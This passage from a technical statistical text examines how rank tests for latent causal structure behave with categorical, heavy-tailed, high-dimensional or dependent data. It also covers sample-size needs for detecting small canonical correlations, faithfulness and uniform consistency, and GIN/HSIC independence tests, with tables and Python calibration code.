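Shuffling is justified because, under the null hypothesis, the remaining canonical variables of the two groups are uncorrelated. Since they are Gaussian, they are also independent, so shuffling does not change their joint distribution. With continuous data, the analyst could shuffle the canonical variables directly. But weighted sums of category codes have no meaning, so the method instead shuffles the answers and applies the weights to the resulting matrix.

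The proof assumes that no two canonical correlations are equal, but the null hypothesis sets two or more of them to zero whenever min(p, q) is at least k + 2. This gap is probably harmless when the true rank is exactly k, because rotating the canonical variables that have zero correlation does not change the statistic.

In the experiments, each comparison used 3,000 random trials and 200 shuffles, with some variables cut into three categories at random points. At the 5% level, the permutation test rejected close to 5% of true null hypotheses across sample sizes, as did the standard test on the original continuous values. The standard test failed to control false rejections when it used the raw codes or the estimated correlations, and with the estimated correlations most of its p-values were near zero.

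To compare power, Dong and colleagues first held each test's actual rate of false rejections at 5%. The permutation test then rarely missed excess rank, and missed it less often as the sample grew. The standard test on categorized data did not improve with larger samples. When all the data were continuous, the permutation test and the standard test had almost the same power.

They also ran the PC algorithm on partly categorized data. This algorithm builds a graph of measured variables from conditional independence tests. The table gives its F1 score, which combines the share of reported edges that are real with the share of real edges found.

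| Test | N = 500 | N = 1,000 | N = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Standard rank test, estimated correlations | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Standard rank test, raw codes | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Fisher's z test, raw codes | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Dong and colleagues combined the permutation test with RLCD on a personality survey of nearly 20,000 people. They found two latent variables behind seven questions on openness and two behind six questions on neuroticism. With raw codes, they had to lower the significance level to about 10⁻¹⁰ before any structure appeared. Nobody knows the correct graph for these questions, so the result is better evidence that the method is usable than that it is accurate.

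The number of shuffles limits how small a significance level the test can use. With 200 shuffles, the smallest p-value above zero is 0.5%, which is too coarse for the 0.05% level that the 1/N rule gives at 2,000 observations. The test also assumes that the underlying variables are Gaussian, or at least that their distribution is known.

*How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap*, published in October 2026, still uses the standard statistic on questionnaire items. The error may be small for questions with many answer options, but only a calibration check can show whether it is. In such a check, the rejection rate rises with the sample size if the test uses raw codes, and is too high but levels off if it uses estimated correlations.

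### A true rank below the one tested

The null hypothesis allows any rank up to r, but the chi-square distribution applies only when the rank is exactly r. Suppose one pair of variables is uncorrelated with another pair, and we test whether the rank of their cross-covariance matrix is at most 1. The statistic uses only the smaller of the two sample canonical correlations. Both are noise, and the smaller of two noise correlations is typically much closer to zero than a single one would be. In large Gaussian samples, the test at the 5% level therefore rejects only 0.35% of the time.

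Tetrad tests are even more conservative in this situation. Drton and Xiao (2013), in *Wald tests of singular hypotheses*, studied the squared tetrad difference divided by its estimated variance. That variance depends on the same four covariances as the tetrad itself, so when all four are zero, its estimate is noise too. For Gaussian data they show that the probability of exceeding a critical value t approaches

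e^(−2t) − √(2πt) (1 − Φ(2√t)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. At the usual 5% critical value of 3.84 this is 0.024%, or about one rejection in 4,100 samples. More data does not help, because the cause is the singular null hypothesis and not the sample size.

A rank test loses power near matrices whose rank is below the hypothesized rank. In the running example, the matrix for {X1, X10} against {X4, X13} has rank 2, but its canonical correlations are only 0.091 and 0.032. At moderate sample sizes it resembles a matrix of rank 0, so the test rejects rank 1 less often than the chi-square calculation suggests.

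A rank test's actual error rate can be lower or higher than its stated rate. In *Improved Inference on the Rank of a Matrix*, Chen and Fang (2018) applied Kleibergen and Paap's test for rank at most 1 to estimates of a 2 by 2 matrix of zeros. The test rejected too rarely when the errors in the four estimated entries were independent with equal variances. It rejected too often when two errors had five times the variance of the others and the errors were strongly correlated. When a Wald test covers several constraints at once, such as many tetrads, its statistic can in some cases grow without limit although the null hypothesis is true. *Wald tests when restrictions are locally singular* (2013) deals with these cases.

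One safeguard when testing whether a matrix has rank at most r is to test every rank from 0 to r and reject the hypothesis only if every test rejects. Chen and Fang tried this on 6 by 6 matrices with 1,000 observations, testing whether the rank was at most 5. The procedure rejected a true null hypothesis 5% of the time when the rank was exactly 5, but almost never when it was lower. Its power was also below 5% against full-rank matrices close to those of lower rank.

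Their own test first estimates the rank and then uses a bootstrap (repeated resampling of the data) to find a critical value for that rank. Resampling the statistic directly would give the wrong distribution, so they resample the estimated matrix and use it to work out how the small singular values vary. In the same simulations, this brought the rejection rate back to 5% and raised the power. The version they recommend for general use can reject too often with 100 observations or fewer.

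The stated error rate of Dong and colleagues' permutation test can also be wrong. The test drops the k largest sample correlations, even if they are only noise, and compares the rest with the full set of shuffled values. When the true rank is below k, the p-values in a calibration check cluster near 1.

### Many variables for the sample size

Subtracting the mean from a variable leaves N values that sum to zero, so each variable is a vector in a space of N − 1 dimensions. The p variables of one group span a p-dimensional subspace, and the q variables of the other span a q-dimensional subspace. If p + q exceeds N − 1, the two subspaces share at least p + q − (N − 1) dimensions. Along each shared dimension, a weighted sum of the first group exactly equals a weighted sum of the second. So if p + q exceeds N, at least two sample canonical correlations equal 1, even if the groups are independent.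 The statistic is then infinite for low ranks because it contains the logarithm of zero.

The correlations are misleading long before that point. If the groups are independent and Gaussian, and p/N and q/N approach fixed values a and b with a + b below 1, random matrix theory shows that the largest sample canonical correlation approaches

√(a(1 − b)) + √(b(1 − a)).

In the running example, the two branches of nine variables have only one nonzero canonical correlation, 0.15. With 200 observations, two independent groups of nine variables would have a largest sample canonical correlation of about 0.4.

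The test allows for some of this growth, so a large sample correlation is not in itself an error. The next table shows rejection rates for the test of rank 0 on independent Gaussian groups with 500 observations. The rates come from the exact mean and variance of the statistic, with a normal approximation for the larger groups.

| Variables in each group | Largest correlation from noise | Rejections at 5%, corrected multiplier | Rejections at 5%, multiplier N |
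|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 5% | 6% |
| 25 | 0.44 | 5% | 26% |
| 50 | 0.60 | 6% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.80 | 19% | 100% |
| 150 | 0.92 | 96% | 100% |

Subtracting (p + q + 3)/2 from N makes a large difference, and software that omits this correction can fail even with fairly small groups of variables. The correction stops working once the total number of variables in the two groups exceeds about a fifth of the number of observations.

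Algorithms for latent hierarchies can test too many variables for the sample size even when clusters are small, because the second group in each test contains all the other active variables. With 500 observations, the corrected test of rank 0 for a pair of variables rejects about 9% of the time against 200 independent variables and 97% of the time against 400, and the p-values collect near zero. Rerunning the simulation with fewer variables or more observations removes the excess rejections.

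### Dependent observations

Measurements taken close together in time, or from members of the same family or school, carry less information than the same number of independent measurements. Suppose that u and v are independent of each other, but that each is correlated with its own past. The variance of their sample covariance is then approximately

(1/N) Σ r_u(h) r_v(h), with the sum over all positive and negative lags h,

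where r_u(h) is the correlation of u with its own value h steps earlier. Dividing N by this sum gives the effective sample size for the test.

If each value in every series is half the previous value plus new noise, the sum is 1.67 and 500 observations count as 300. The test then rejects at the same rates as in the 1.67 row of the heavy-tails table, 13% for two pairs and 45% for a pair against 16 variables. With nine tenths instead of half, the sum is 9.5 and 500 observations count as about 52. But if only one of the two groups is correlated over time, the sum is 1 and the test remains valid.

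For clustered samples with m members in each cluster, the factor is 1 + (m − 1)c_u c_v, where c_u and c_v are the correlations between members of the same cluster. In school classes of 25 with both correlations at 0.2, the factor is 1.96. A test on two pairs then rejects a true null hypothesis 16% of the time.

Chen and Fang's method can handle such data, since it requires only an estimate of the matrix and a resampling scheme that reproduces the estimate's variability. The analyst can resample blocks of consecutive observations for a time series, or whole clusters for clustered data. Shuffling individual rows would destroy the dependence and produce a reference distribution that is too narrow. A calibration check that simulates independent rows will not reveal this error, so the test will wrongly appear accurate.

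### A calibration check

If a test is well calibrated and the true rank equals the rank tested, its p-values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so about 5% fall below 0.05 and 20% below 0.20. An analyst can check a test's calibration by simulating many datasets of known rank and running the test on each. The Python program below runs this check for the four-variable model with 500 observations.

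```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import chi2

def p_value(X, Y, r):
    N, p, q = len(X), X.shape[1], Y.shape[1]
    Qx = np.linalg.qr(X - X.mean(0))[0]
    Qy = np.linalg.qr(Y - Y.mean(0))[0]
    rho = np.linalg.svd(Qx.T @ Qy, compute_uv=False)
    stat = -(N - (p + q + 3) / 2) * np.log(1 - rho[r:] ** 2).sum()
    return chi2.sf(stat, (p - r) * (q - r))

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
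N, a = 500, np.array([0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4])
pvals = []
for _ in range(2000):
    L = rng.standard_normal((N, 1))
    Z = L * a + rng.standard_normal((N, 4)) * np.sqrt(1 - a ** 2)
    # Z /= np.sqrt(rng.chisquare(10, (N, 1)) / 10)  # shared heavy tails
    # Z = np.digitize(Z, [-0.5, 1.0])               # three categories
    pvals.append(p_value(Z[:, :2], Z[:, 2:], 1))
print(np.mean(np.array(pvals) < 0.05))
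```

With 2,000 datasets, a correct test should give a share between about 4% and 6%. Removing the first # from either marked line adds heavy tails or categories. A histogram of the p-values gives more information than this single share. To compare the p-values formally with the uniform distribution, the analyst can find the largest gap between x and the share of p-values below x. With 2,000 datasets, a correct test gives a gap above 0.03 about 5% of the time.

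For a real dataset, the simulation should copy the group sizes, the number of observations, the answer categories and any dependence between rows. With continuous data, the analyst can instead alter the data so that the rank is exactly r. To do this, the analyst calculates the sample canonical variables and, in one group, subtracts from each canonical variable after the r-th the part that its partner in the other group predicts. The analyst then samples rows from the altered data with replacement and repeats the test on each resampled dataset.

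This procedure preserves a scale that the variables share, which row shuffling would remove. Allaire and Lepage note that zero correlation does not imply independence in elliptical populations unless κ is zero, so a faulty test can look sound on a shuffled dataset. Drawing rows with replacement also creates duplicates, which distort the results when there are many variables. Simulating new data is better in that case.

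The simulated p-values can also be used to correct the test. If 5% of them lie below 0.0037, as happens in large samples for two pairs with 1 + κ = 2.2, then rejecting only when the p-value is below 0.0037 gives an actual false rejection rate of 5%. *Empirically Calibrated Conditional Independence Tests* (2026) applies a similar idea to conditional independence tests. In an experiment with 200 observations and ten conditioning variables, calibration brought the actual false rejection rate much closer to the stated one but reduced power somewhat.

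Checking a test's error rate at a very small significance level takes many more simulations. At a level of 0.05%, a correct test would reject about one of 2,000 simulated datasets, which is too few to estimate the rate. With 100,000 datasets it would reject about 50, enough to measure the rate to within roughly 30%.

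## How much data one rank decision needs

The significance level does not limit the rate of false deficiencies, which depends on the sample size and on the smallest canonical correlation that should be nonzero. A standard power calculation gives the sample size needed to detect a correlation of a given size, and in the running example this sample size is very different for the lower and upper layers.

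### From a correlation to a sample size

Suppose an algorithm tests rank r on a matrix whose true rank is r + 1, so the test should reject. Let ρ be the last nonzero canonical correlation. When the null hypothesis is false, the statistic approximately follows a noncentral chi-square distribution with the usual degrees of freedom and noncentrality parameter λ. This parameter is roughly the value of the statistic computed from the true covariances instead of the sample ones. Satorra and Saris (1985), in *Power of the Likelihood Ratio Test in Covariance Structure Analysis*, derived a procedure of this kind for likelihood ratio tests on covariances. For the rank test, only one term of the sum in the statistic is nonzero when the true covariances are used, so λ ≈ −N log(1 − ρ²).

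With one degree of freedom, the noncentral chi-square is the square of a normal variable with variance 1 and mean √λ. A 5% test rejects when this variable is beyond ±1.96. A normal variable exceeds its own mean minus 0.84 in 80% of samples, so 80% power requires √λ = 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, or λ = 7.85. Solving for N gives

N ≈ λ / (−log(1 − ρ²)).

The small-sample correction adds (p + q + 3)/2 observations, which is 3.5 for two pairs. When ρ is small, −log(1 − ρ²) is close to ρ², so halving the correlation quadruples the required sample.

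Satorra, Saris and de Pijper (1991), in *A comparison of several approximations to the power function*, found that other expressions for λ give similar values when the truth is close to the null hypothesis. At ρ = 0.2, for example, replacing the logarithm with ρ² changes N from 192 to 196, and replacing it with ρ²/(1 − ρ²) changes N to 188.

### The same question at two heights

In the first round of the running example, the matrix for {X1, X4} against {X2, X5} shows whether X1 and X4 have different parents. The correlation within each group is 0.0625. Across the groups it is 0.25 for children of the same latent variable and 0.0625 otherwise. By symmetry, the second pair of canonical variables is X1 − X4 and X2 − X5.

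1. Their covariance is 2 × (0.25 − 0.0625) = 0.375.
2. Each has variance 2 × (1 − 0.0625) = 1.875.
3. Their correlation is ρ = 0.375 / 1.875 = 0.2.
4. Then −log(1 − 0.04) = 0.0408, and N ≈ 7.85 / 0.0408 ≈ 192, or about 200 with the correction.

One level up, the matrix for {X1, X10} against {X4, X13} shows whether L1 and L4 have different parents. The correlation within each group is now 0.03125, and the correlations between the groups are 0.0625 for variables on the same branch and 0.03125 otherwise.

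1. The covariance of X1 − X10 and X4 − X13 is 2 × (0.0625 − 0.03125) = 0.0625.
2. Each has variance 2 × (1 − 0.03125) = 1.9375.
3. Their correlation is ρ = 0.0625 / 1.9375 = 1/31, or about 0.032.
4. Then −log(1 − 1/961) = 0.001041, and N ≈ 7.85 / 0.001041 ≈ 7,540.

The upper decision needs about 38 times as much data because its correlation is 6.2 times smaller. Most of that drop comes from the two extra edges on each route between measured variables. Correlations multiply along a route, so two edges of 0.5 divide them by four. The remaining factor of about 1.5 arises because the test depends on the difference between same-parent and different-parent correlations. Subtracting the smaller correlation removes a quarter of the larger one in the lower matrix and half in the upper matrix.

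The next table gives the approximate chance of a false deficiency at the 5% level.

| N | {X1, X4} against {X2, X5} | {X1, X10} against {X4, X13} |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 19% | 93% |
| 500 | under 1% | 89% |
| 2,000 | almost 0% | 70% |
| 5,000 | almost 0% | 37% |
| 10,000 | almost 0% | 10% |

The top entries of the last column are somewhat optimistic, because with a few hundred observations the upper matrix resembles one of rank 0. All the figures also assume a well-calibrated test.

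Both decisions need more data when the significance level α shrinks as the sample size N grows. At α = 1/N, one of the choices that make the estimated rank correct in the limit, the lower decision needs about 360 observations for 80% power and the upper one needs about 23,400.

### Using all the children

A test can also use all three children of each latent variable. For the upper decision, the children of L1 and L4 are tested against those of L2 and L5, with six variables in each group. The sum of three children correlates at 0.71 with their latent parent, compared with 0.5 for a single child. The second canonical correlation rises from 1/31 to 1/15, or about 0.067.

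If the test still had one degree of freedom, about 1,760 observations would be enough. But it now has (6 − 1)(6 − 1) = 25, because the analysis has to estimate the weights of the children. The 5% critical value rises from 3.84 to 37.65, and λ has to rise with it. Python can solve for λ:

```python
from scipy.stats import chi2, ncx2
from scipy.optimize import brentq
df = 25
crit = chi2.isf(0.05, df)
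print(brentq(lambda l: ncx2.sf(crit, df, l) - 0.80, 0.1, 200))
```

The answer is about 22.8, and dividing it by −log(1 − 1/225) = 0.00445 gives an N of about 5,100. Tripling the number of variables reduces the observations needed by only a third. An analyst who already trusts the lower clusters could instead sum each latent variable's children with equal weights and test the four sums, which needs only 1,760 observations. Fixed weights can't raise the rank, so the test remains valid even if equal weights are not the best ones.

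The procedure of Huang and colleagues tests each group against everything else in the active set. In the first round, it tests {X1, X4} against the other 16 measured variables. The second canonical correlation is 0.258 with 15 degrees of freedom, and the test needs about 280 observations. In the second round, it tests the six children of L1 and L4 against the 12 children of the other four latent variables. The second canonical correlation is then 0.091 with 55 degrees of freedom, and the test needs almost 3,800 observations. With this procedure, the ratio of sample sizes between the layers falls from 38 to about 13. The noncentral chi-square becomes unreliable for much larger groups. Sakurai's *Asymptotic expansions of test statistics for dimensionality and additional information* derives approximations to both the error rate and the power when the number of variables grows with the sample.

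### What stronger edges change

The sample sizes are sensitive to edge strength. The next table covers the tests on two pairs again, with the same correlation on every edge of the tree.

| Correlation on each edge | ρ, lower | N, lower | ρ, upper | N, upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 1,150 | 0.006 | 243,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 200 | 0.032 | 7,540 |
| 0.7 | 0.329 | 70 | 0.087 | 1,050 |
| 0.9 | 0.448 | 40 | 0.160 | 310 |

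When edges are strong, samples of ordinary size are enough to recover the upper layer. In their simulations, Huang and colleagues drew coefficients between 0.5 and 5 in absolute value and, in the Gaussian case, noise variances between 1 and 5. At the midpoints of these ranges, a coefficient of 2.75 and noise variances of 3, an edge below a root has a correlation of 0.94, and an edge one layer further down has 0.99. Their recovery rates with 2,000 to 10,000 observations therefore give little indication of how the method would perform on survey questions with correlations around 0.5.

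However, a stronger edge does not always reduce the amount of data needed. If only the edge between R1 and R2 rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the upper decision needs about 711,000 observations, because R1 and R2 are then almost the same variable and correlations across branches are almost as large as those within a branch.

### Near-violations of faithfulness

Rank faithfulness excludes coefficients that happen to make a matrix exactly deficient, but allows those that make it almost deficient. In a tree, such near-violations require very weak edges or latent variables that almost coincide. Weak correlations are common when routes are long. If the correlation on each edge is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the product along two edges is below 0.01 in absolute value with probability 6%. This probability rises to 32% for four edges, the distance from X1 to X4, and to 51% for five, the distance from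 X1 to X10.

When variables have several latent parents, near-violations also occur with strong edges. Suppose that P and Q are uncorrelated latent variables with variance 1, and that noise brings the variance of each measured variable to 1:

A1 = 0.6P + 0.6Q + noise, A2 = 0.5P + 0.45Q + noise, B1 = 0.6P + noise, B2 = 0.6Q + noise.

The matrix between {A1, A2} and {B1, B2} has rank 2, but A1 and A2 combine P and Q in almost the same proportions, so both measure nearly the same variable, P + Q. The second canonical correlation is only 0.025, and detecting it takes about 12,600 observations, even though every coefficient is at least 0.45. If the last coefficient of A2 were 0.50 instead of 0.45, the rank would be exactly 1 and there would be no second correlation to detect at any sample size.

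Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, describe the same problem for ordinary correlations. Let X be the number of cigarettes a person smokes, Y a later measure of disease and Z an unmeasured common cause, all with variance 1. If X = aZ + noise and Y = bX + cZ + noise, the covariance of X and Y is b + ac. When b = 0.72, a = 0.9 and c = −0.8, the covariance is exactly zero, even though smoking has a large effect. Faithfulness excludes this case but not b = 0.73, which gives a correlation of 0.01. Detecting a correlation that small takes about 78,500 observations.

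### Pointwise and uniform consistency

A procedure is pointwise consistent if, for every distribution that satisfies the assumptions, the probability of a wrong answer goes to zero as the sample grows. The sample size needed for a given error rate may depend on the distribution, and since the analyst doesn't know the true distribution, pointwise consistency doesn't guarantee that any particular sample size is enough. Uniform consistency means that, for a given error rate, one sample size is enough for all the distributions except those where the effect of interest is nonzero but smaller than some chosen size.

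Robins and colleagues proved that in the smoking example, faithfulness allows pointwise consistent tests of whether X causes Y, but not uniformly consistent ones. They let a test return "no decision", as long as it settles on a definite answer for at least one distribution. For every sample size N, there is a faithful distribution in which X has a large effect on Y, but the two are so nearly independent that the effect cannot be detected from N observations. The theorem applies to any form of test, including Bayesian and score-based methods. It also rules out confidence intervals that are valid for every faithful distribution and eventually exclude false values.

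Robins and colleagues prove the same result when there are no hidden variables and the task is to find the direction of an arrow among four measured ones. For linear Gaussian models that may contain latent variables, they show that measuring more variables does not help. Because a randomized experiment removes the influence of Z on X, it does help.

These theorems concern the effect of one variable on another, not the shape of a latent hierarchy, but the argument carries over. In the running example, let the correlation between R1 and R2 approach 1 while the other edges stay at 0.5. The graph has two upper latent variables until the correlation reaches exactly 1, when they merge into a single variable with six children. For any fixed N, a correlation close enough to 1 makes the distribution of the whole dataset almost identical under the two graphs, so no procedure can be right with high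 probability under both. Rank faithfulness alone is therefore not enough to determine how large a sample is needed. Confusing the two graphs is a mild mistake here, since R1 and R2 are nearly interchangeable. The mistake is serious in the example with P and Q, where the test suggests a single parent but there are two uncorrelated ones.

Sample-size guarantees are easier to obtain for a single rank test on Gaussian data than for a graph search. The distribution of the sample canonical correlations depends only on the true ones, so one sample size can be enough to detect any true correlation above a chosen value. Robins and colleagues similarly note that uniformly consistent tests of association exist. Less is known about rank tests on more general estimates. Chen and Fang write that it appears challenging to prove that their test keeps its stated error rate under arbitrary small changes to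 a matrix that satisfies the null hypothesis.

### How common near-violations are

How much a worst-case theorem matters depends on how often the bad cases occur. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) measured this for graphs of measured variables in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*. They drew each coefficient uniformly between −1 and 1, gave every noise term variance 1, and counted how often at least one partial correlation that should be nonzero had magnitude at most a threshold δ. Each partial correlation is zero on a curved surface in the space of coefficients. The surface has no volume, but the region within a small distance of it does. Larger graphs have more of these surfaces, and the surfaces are more curved.

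For three types of graph they proved lower bounds on the share of coefficients that fail. With ten variables the bounds are as follows.

| Graph | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 61% | 9% | 1% |
| Single cycle, ignoring arrow directions | 99% | 37% | 4% |
| Two variables, each linked to all the other eight | over 99% | over 99% | 64% |

In simulations of random graphs with ten variables and two neighbours per variable on average, nearly all sets of coefficients failed at a partial-correlation threshold of 0.1, about 90% at 0.01 and about 70% at 0.001. An algorithm does not need every partial correlation, but counting only those between neighbouring variables, with limited conditioning sets, lowered the failure rates only slightly. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.001 with 80% power takes almost 8 million observations.

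Uhler and colleagues then required the coefficients to have absolute values of at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. This greatly reduced the failures in trees, where the size of a partial correlation depends on the product of the coefficients along a single path. It helped less for cycles and hardly at all for the third type of graph, in which many paths connect the same variables and can cancel each other however strong they are. The hierarchies that Huang and colleagues aim to recover may also have several paths between two variables, so strong edges may not prevent failures there as well as they do in the running example.

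Uhler and colleagues' percentages describe partial correlations among measured variables, so they don't carry over to rank tests for latent clusters, which depend on determinants of cross-covariance matrices. The geometry is the same because these determinants are also polynomials in the coefficients, but the number and shapes of the polynomials differ. The percentages do apply directly where an algorithm uses rank tests to check conditional independence among measured variables, as RLCD does.

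The results also depend on the coefficients being uniformly distributed. A distribution with more weight near zero would produce more near-violations, and one with more weight near −1 and 1 would produce fewer.

### Why measure zero does not settle the matter

Zhang and Spirtes (2003), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, call the argument that violations have measure zero perhaps the most powerful defence of faithfulness. It is a good reason to expect the right answer in the limit. But at a fixed N, a test also fails on coefficients near a violation, and the set of such coefficients has positive probability.

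A further defence, which Robins and colleagues point out, is that the set of troublesome distributions shrinks as the sample grows, so its probability under a fixed, smooth prior goes to zero. Uniform consistency is a worst-case standard, and a Bayesian can reasonably accept a weaker one. However, how quickly the probability falls depends on the prior. Robins and colleagues also show that if the prior probability of no hidden common cause is small enough relative to the sample size, the Bayesian test in the smoking example remains inconclusive.

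Alternatively, a stronger assumption makes uniform consistency possible. Zhang and Spirtes assume strong faithfulness, which requires every partial correlation that the graph does not force to zero to exceed a fixed positive constant. The constant can be arbitrarily small, but the assumption excludes a set of coefficients with positive volume, and Uhler and colleagues show how large that set can be. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects* (Spirtes and Zhang, 2014) uses a weaker condition called k-triangle-faithfulness, but according to Uhler and colleagues, its method returns "undecidable" in some cases.

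For rank tests, the corresponding assumption is that every canonical correlation the graph does not force to zero has at least some minimum size. The power formula gives the smallest correlation that a test can reliably detect in a given sample. For two pairs of variables at the 5% level with 80% power, this limit is about 0.125 with 500 observations, 0.063 with 2,000 and 0.028 with 10,000. The data cannot rule out nonzero correlations below the limit, because they would look like zero. In the running example with 2,000 observations, the correlation for the lower decision is 0.2, well above the limit, but the correlation for the upper decision is 0.032, about half the limit.

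## Testing independence when the noise is not Gaussian

Rank tests use only covariances. In Gaussian data, covariances capture all the dependence between variables, so two jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. Non-Gaussian variables can be uncorrelated but still dependent, and this remaining dependence can show which of two latent variables causes the other. In the running example, rank tests connect R1 with R2 but do not determine the direction of the arrow between them.

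The test is simplest without latent variables. If X causes Y linearly, regressing Y on X leaves only Y's own noise, which is independent of X. Regressing X on Y leaves a mixture of both variables' noise, which is uncorrelated with Y but depends on it unless the noise is Gaussian. *Generalized Independent Noise Condition for Estimating Latent Variable Causal Graphs* (2020) extended this test to latent variables as the generalized independent noise (GIN) condition. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2023) then used it in *Generalized Independent Noise Condition for Estimating Causal Structure with Latent Variables* to recover hierarchies in which several latent variables may share the same children.

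### The GIN condition

Let Y and Z be two groups of measured variables.

1. Find weights ω, not all zero, that make the combination ωᵀY uncorrelated with every variable in Z.
2. Test whether ωᵀY is independent of Z. If it is, the ordered pair (Z, Y) satisfies the GIN condition.

Suitable weights exist only if the rank of the cross-covariance matrix is lower than the number of variables in Y. The first step is therefore a rank condition, and only the second step uses information beyond covariances.

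To find the direction between R1 and R2, write R2 = 0.5R1 + n, where n is the noise of R2. The measured variables are then

X1 = 0.25R1 + u1, X4 = 0.25R1 + u4, X10 = 0.125R1 + 0.25n + u10, X13 = 0.125R1 + 0.25n + u13,

where each u is the independent noise that enters below R1 and R2.

First let Z be X4 and let Y contain X1 and X10. Their covariances with X4 are 0.0625 and 0.03125, so X10 − 0.5X1 is uncorrelated with X4. This combination equals 0.25n + u10 − 0.5u1. R1 cancels, so the combination shares no term with X4 and the GIN condition holds.

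Let Z be X13 and keep the same Y. The uncorrelated combination is X1 − 0.5X10, which equals 0.1875R1 − 0.125n + u1 − 0.5u10. It shares R1 and n with X13, but their contributions to the covariance cancel. *Causal Discovery for Linear DAGs with Dependent Latent Variables via Higher-order Cumulants* restates the Darmois-Skitovich theorem, which implies that two sums of independent terms can be independent only if every term they share is Gaussian. The condition therefore fails if R1 or n is not Gaussian. The condition holds when Z is a descendant of R1 and fails when Z is a descendant of R2, so R1 causes R2.

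The covariance matrix has rank 1 in both tests, so ranks cannot distinguish them. Xie and colleagues prove, assuming rank faithfulness, that the GIN condition also restricts where the separating variables lie. Every route between Z and Y must pass through a separating variable from which arrows lead down to Y, and there must be fewer separating variables than variables in Y. R1 meets this requirement in the first test. In the second, the route from X13 to X10 turns downward at R2 and the route to X1 turns downward at R1, so no single variable meets the requirement.

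Three-variable tests of this kind are also called Triad constraints. The cumulant paper misprints their weight as Cov(Xi, Xk)/Cov(Xi, Xk), which always equals 1. The denominator should be Cov(Xj, Xk).

GIN also works with slightly sparser graphs. For each set of k latent variables, it needs 2k pure children and one other neighbour, while the rank algorithm of Huang and colleagues needs k + 1 pure children and k + 1 other neighbours. A single latent variable therefore needs three neighbours instead of four. Xie and colleagues also give two four-variable graphs that imply the same ranks but different GIN conditions. Only one of these graphs has an edge between two measured variables.

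### The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion

The second step needs a test that can detect any form of dependence. The usual choice is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. It relies on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two values are. The most common one is the Gaussian kernel,

k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / 2σ²),

which is 1 when the values are equal and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The width σ controls how fast it falls.

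To compute the HSIC statistic from N observations, the analyst fills one N by N table with the similarities between all pairs of values of ωᵀY and another with those for a variable in Z, then centres the first table so that every row and column averages zero. The statistic is the average product of matching entries over all N² cells. It is large when observations that are similar on one variable also tend to be similar on the other. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, describe HSIC as the squared norm of a cross-covariance operator. In effect, it adds up squared covariances between many functions of one variable and many functions of the other. With a Gaussian kernel, its true value is zero only when the variables are independent.

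If the variables are independent, N times the statistic approaches a weighted sum of chi-square variables. The weights depend on the distributions of both variables, so there is no universal table of critical values. Software either fits a gamma distribution with the right mean and variance or shuffles one variable many times and recalculates the statistic each time.

Time and memory both grow as N². At 10,000 observations, each table has 100 million entries and takes up 800 megabytes in double precision. To limit time and memory, the cumulant paper runs HSIC on a random 2,000 observations whenever the sample is larger. With 16,000 observations, its independence tests use only an eighth of the data and have no more power than they would with 2,000.

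When Z contains several variables, Xie and colleagues test them one at a time, because HSIC becomes less accurate as the dimension of Z grows. In a linear model whose noise terms are all non-Gaussian, separate tests are enough in principle, because a combination that is independent of each variable in Z shares no noise term with any of them. Xie and colleagues then combine the p-values by Fisher's method, which compares −2 Σ log p with a chi-square distribution that has two degrees of freedom per p-value. This is exact only if the p-values are independent. In the extreme case of 16 identical p-values, a 5% test would reject a true null hypothesis 24% of the time. The distortion is small in the running example, where the measured variables are only weakly correlated.

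### Where the errors come from

The test uses weights estimated from the data, and these can be imprecise. In the first test above, the true weight on X1 is 0.5, but the standard error of its estimate is about 0.79 with 500 observations, because the estimate divides by a covariance of only 0.0625. Even with 10,000 observations the standard error is 0.18. An error in the weight leaves some of R1 in the combination, which then depends on X4 even though the GIN condition is true. This makes false rejections more common. But the weights are also chosen to make the combination's sample covariance with X4 zero, and shuffled data do not reproduce this, which makes false rejections rarer. The actual error rate can therefore be higher or lower than the stated one.

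Estimating the weights on one half of the sample and testing on the other does not solve the problem. Error in the estimated weights leaves a covariance as large as the sampling noise in the second half, so a 5% test for linear dependence would wrongly reject about 17% of the time. Simulations can measure the actual rate, provided they re-estimate the weights in every dataset.

A very wide kernel is a particular problem for GIN because HSIC then measures little besides ordinary covariance, which the first step has already made zero. The test therefore almost always accepts independence. With a very narrow kernel, each observation resembles only itself, so the statistic hardly changes when the data are shuffled. A common compromise is to set the kernel width σ to the median distance between observations, but this does not guarantee good power.

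Low power can create false clusters, as in rank tests, and it makes both directions look acceptable in the direction test. Suppose every noise term in the running example follows a shifted exponential distribution, which is strongly skewed. In the test with X13, the correlation between X13 and the square of the combination is then only 0.005, so a test based on this correlation would need about 277,000 observations for 80% power at the 5% level. The rank test that separates the parents of L1 and L4 needs 7,540. The direction test would need about 4,000 if the measured variables were direct children of R1 and R2. HSIC combines many such features and could do better or worse than any one of them.

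Noise close to Gaussian weakens the signal further. Xie and colleagues prove that in a fully Gaussian model the combination is always independent of Z, so the GIN condition holds whatever the graph. The result depends on the shape of the distributions of the terms that the combination and Z share. If R1 and n are Gaussian, both directions pass the test, even when measurement noise heavily skews the survey answers.

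Dependent noise causes the opposite error. Shah and Peters give an example in which X and Y are each the product of a shared variable and a separate, independent Gaussian factor. Regressing X and Y on the shared variable leaves residuals that are uncorrelated but whose squares are correlated. A scale factor shared by all of a respondent's answers has the same effect, and it also distorts rank tests. A GIN test will then reject real clusters, and more often as the sample grows.

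### What the impossibility theorem covers

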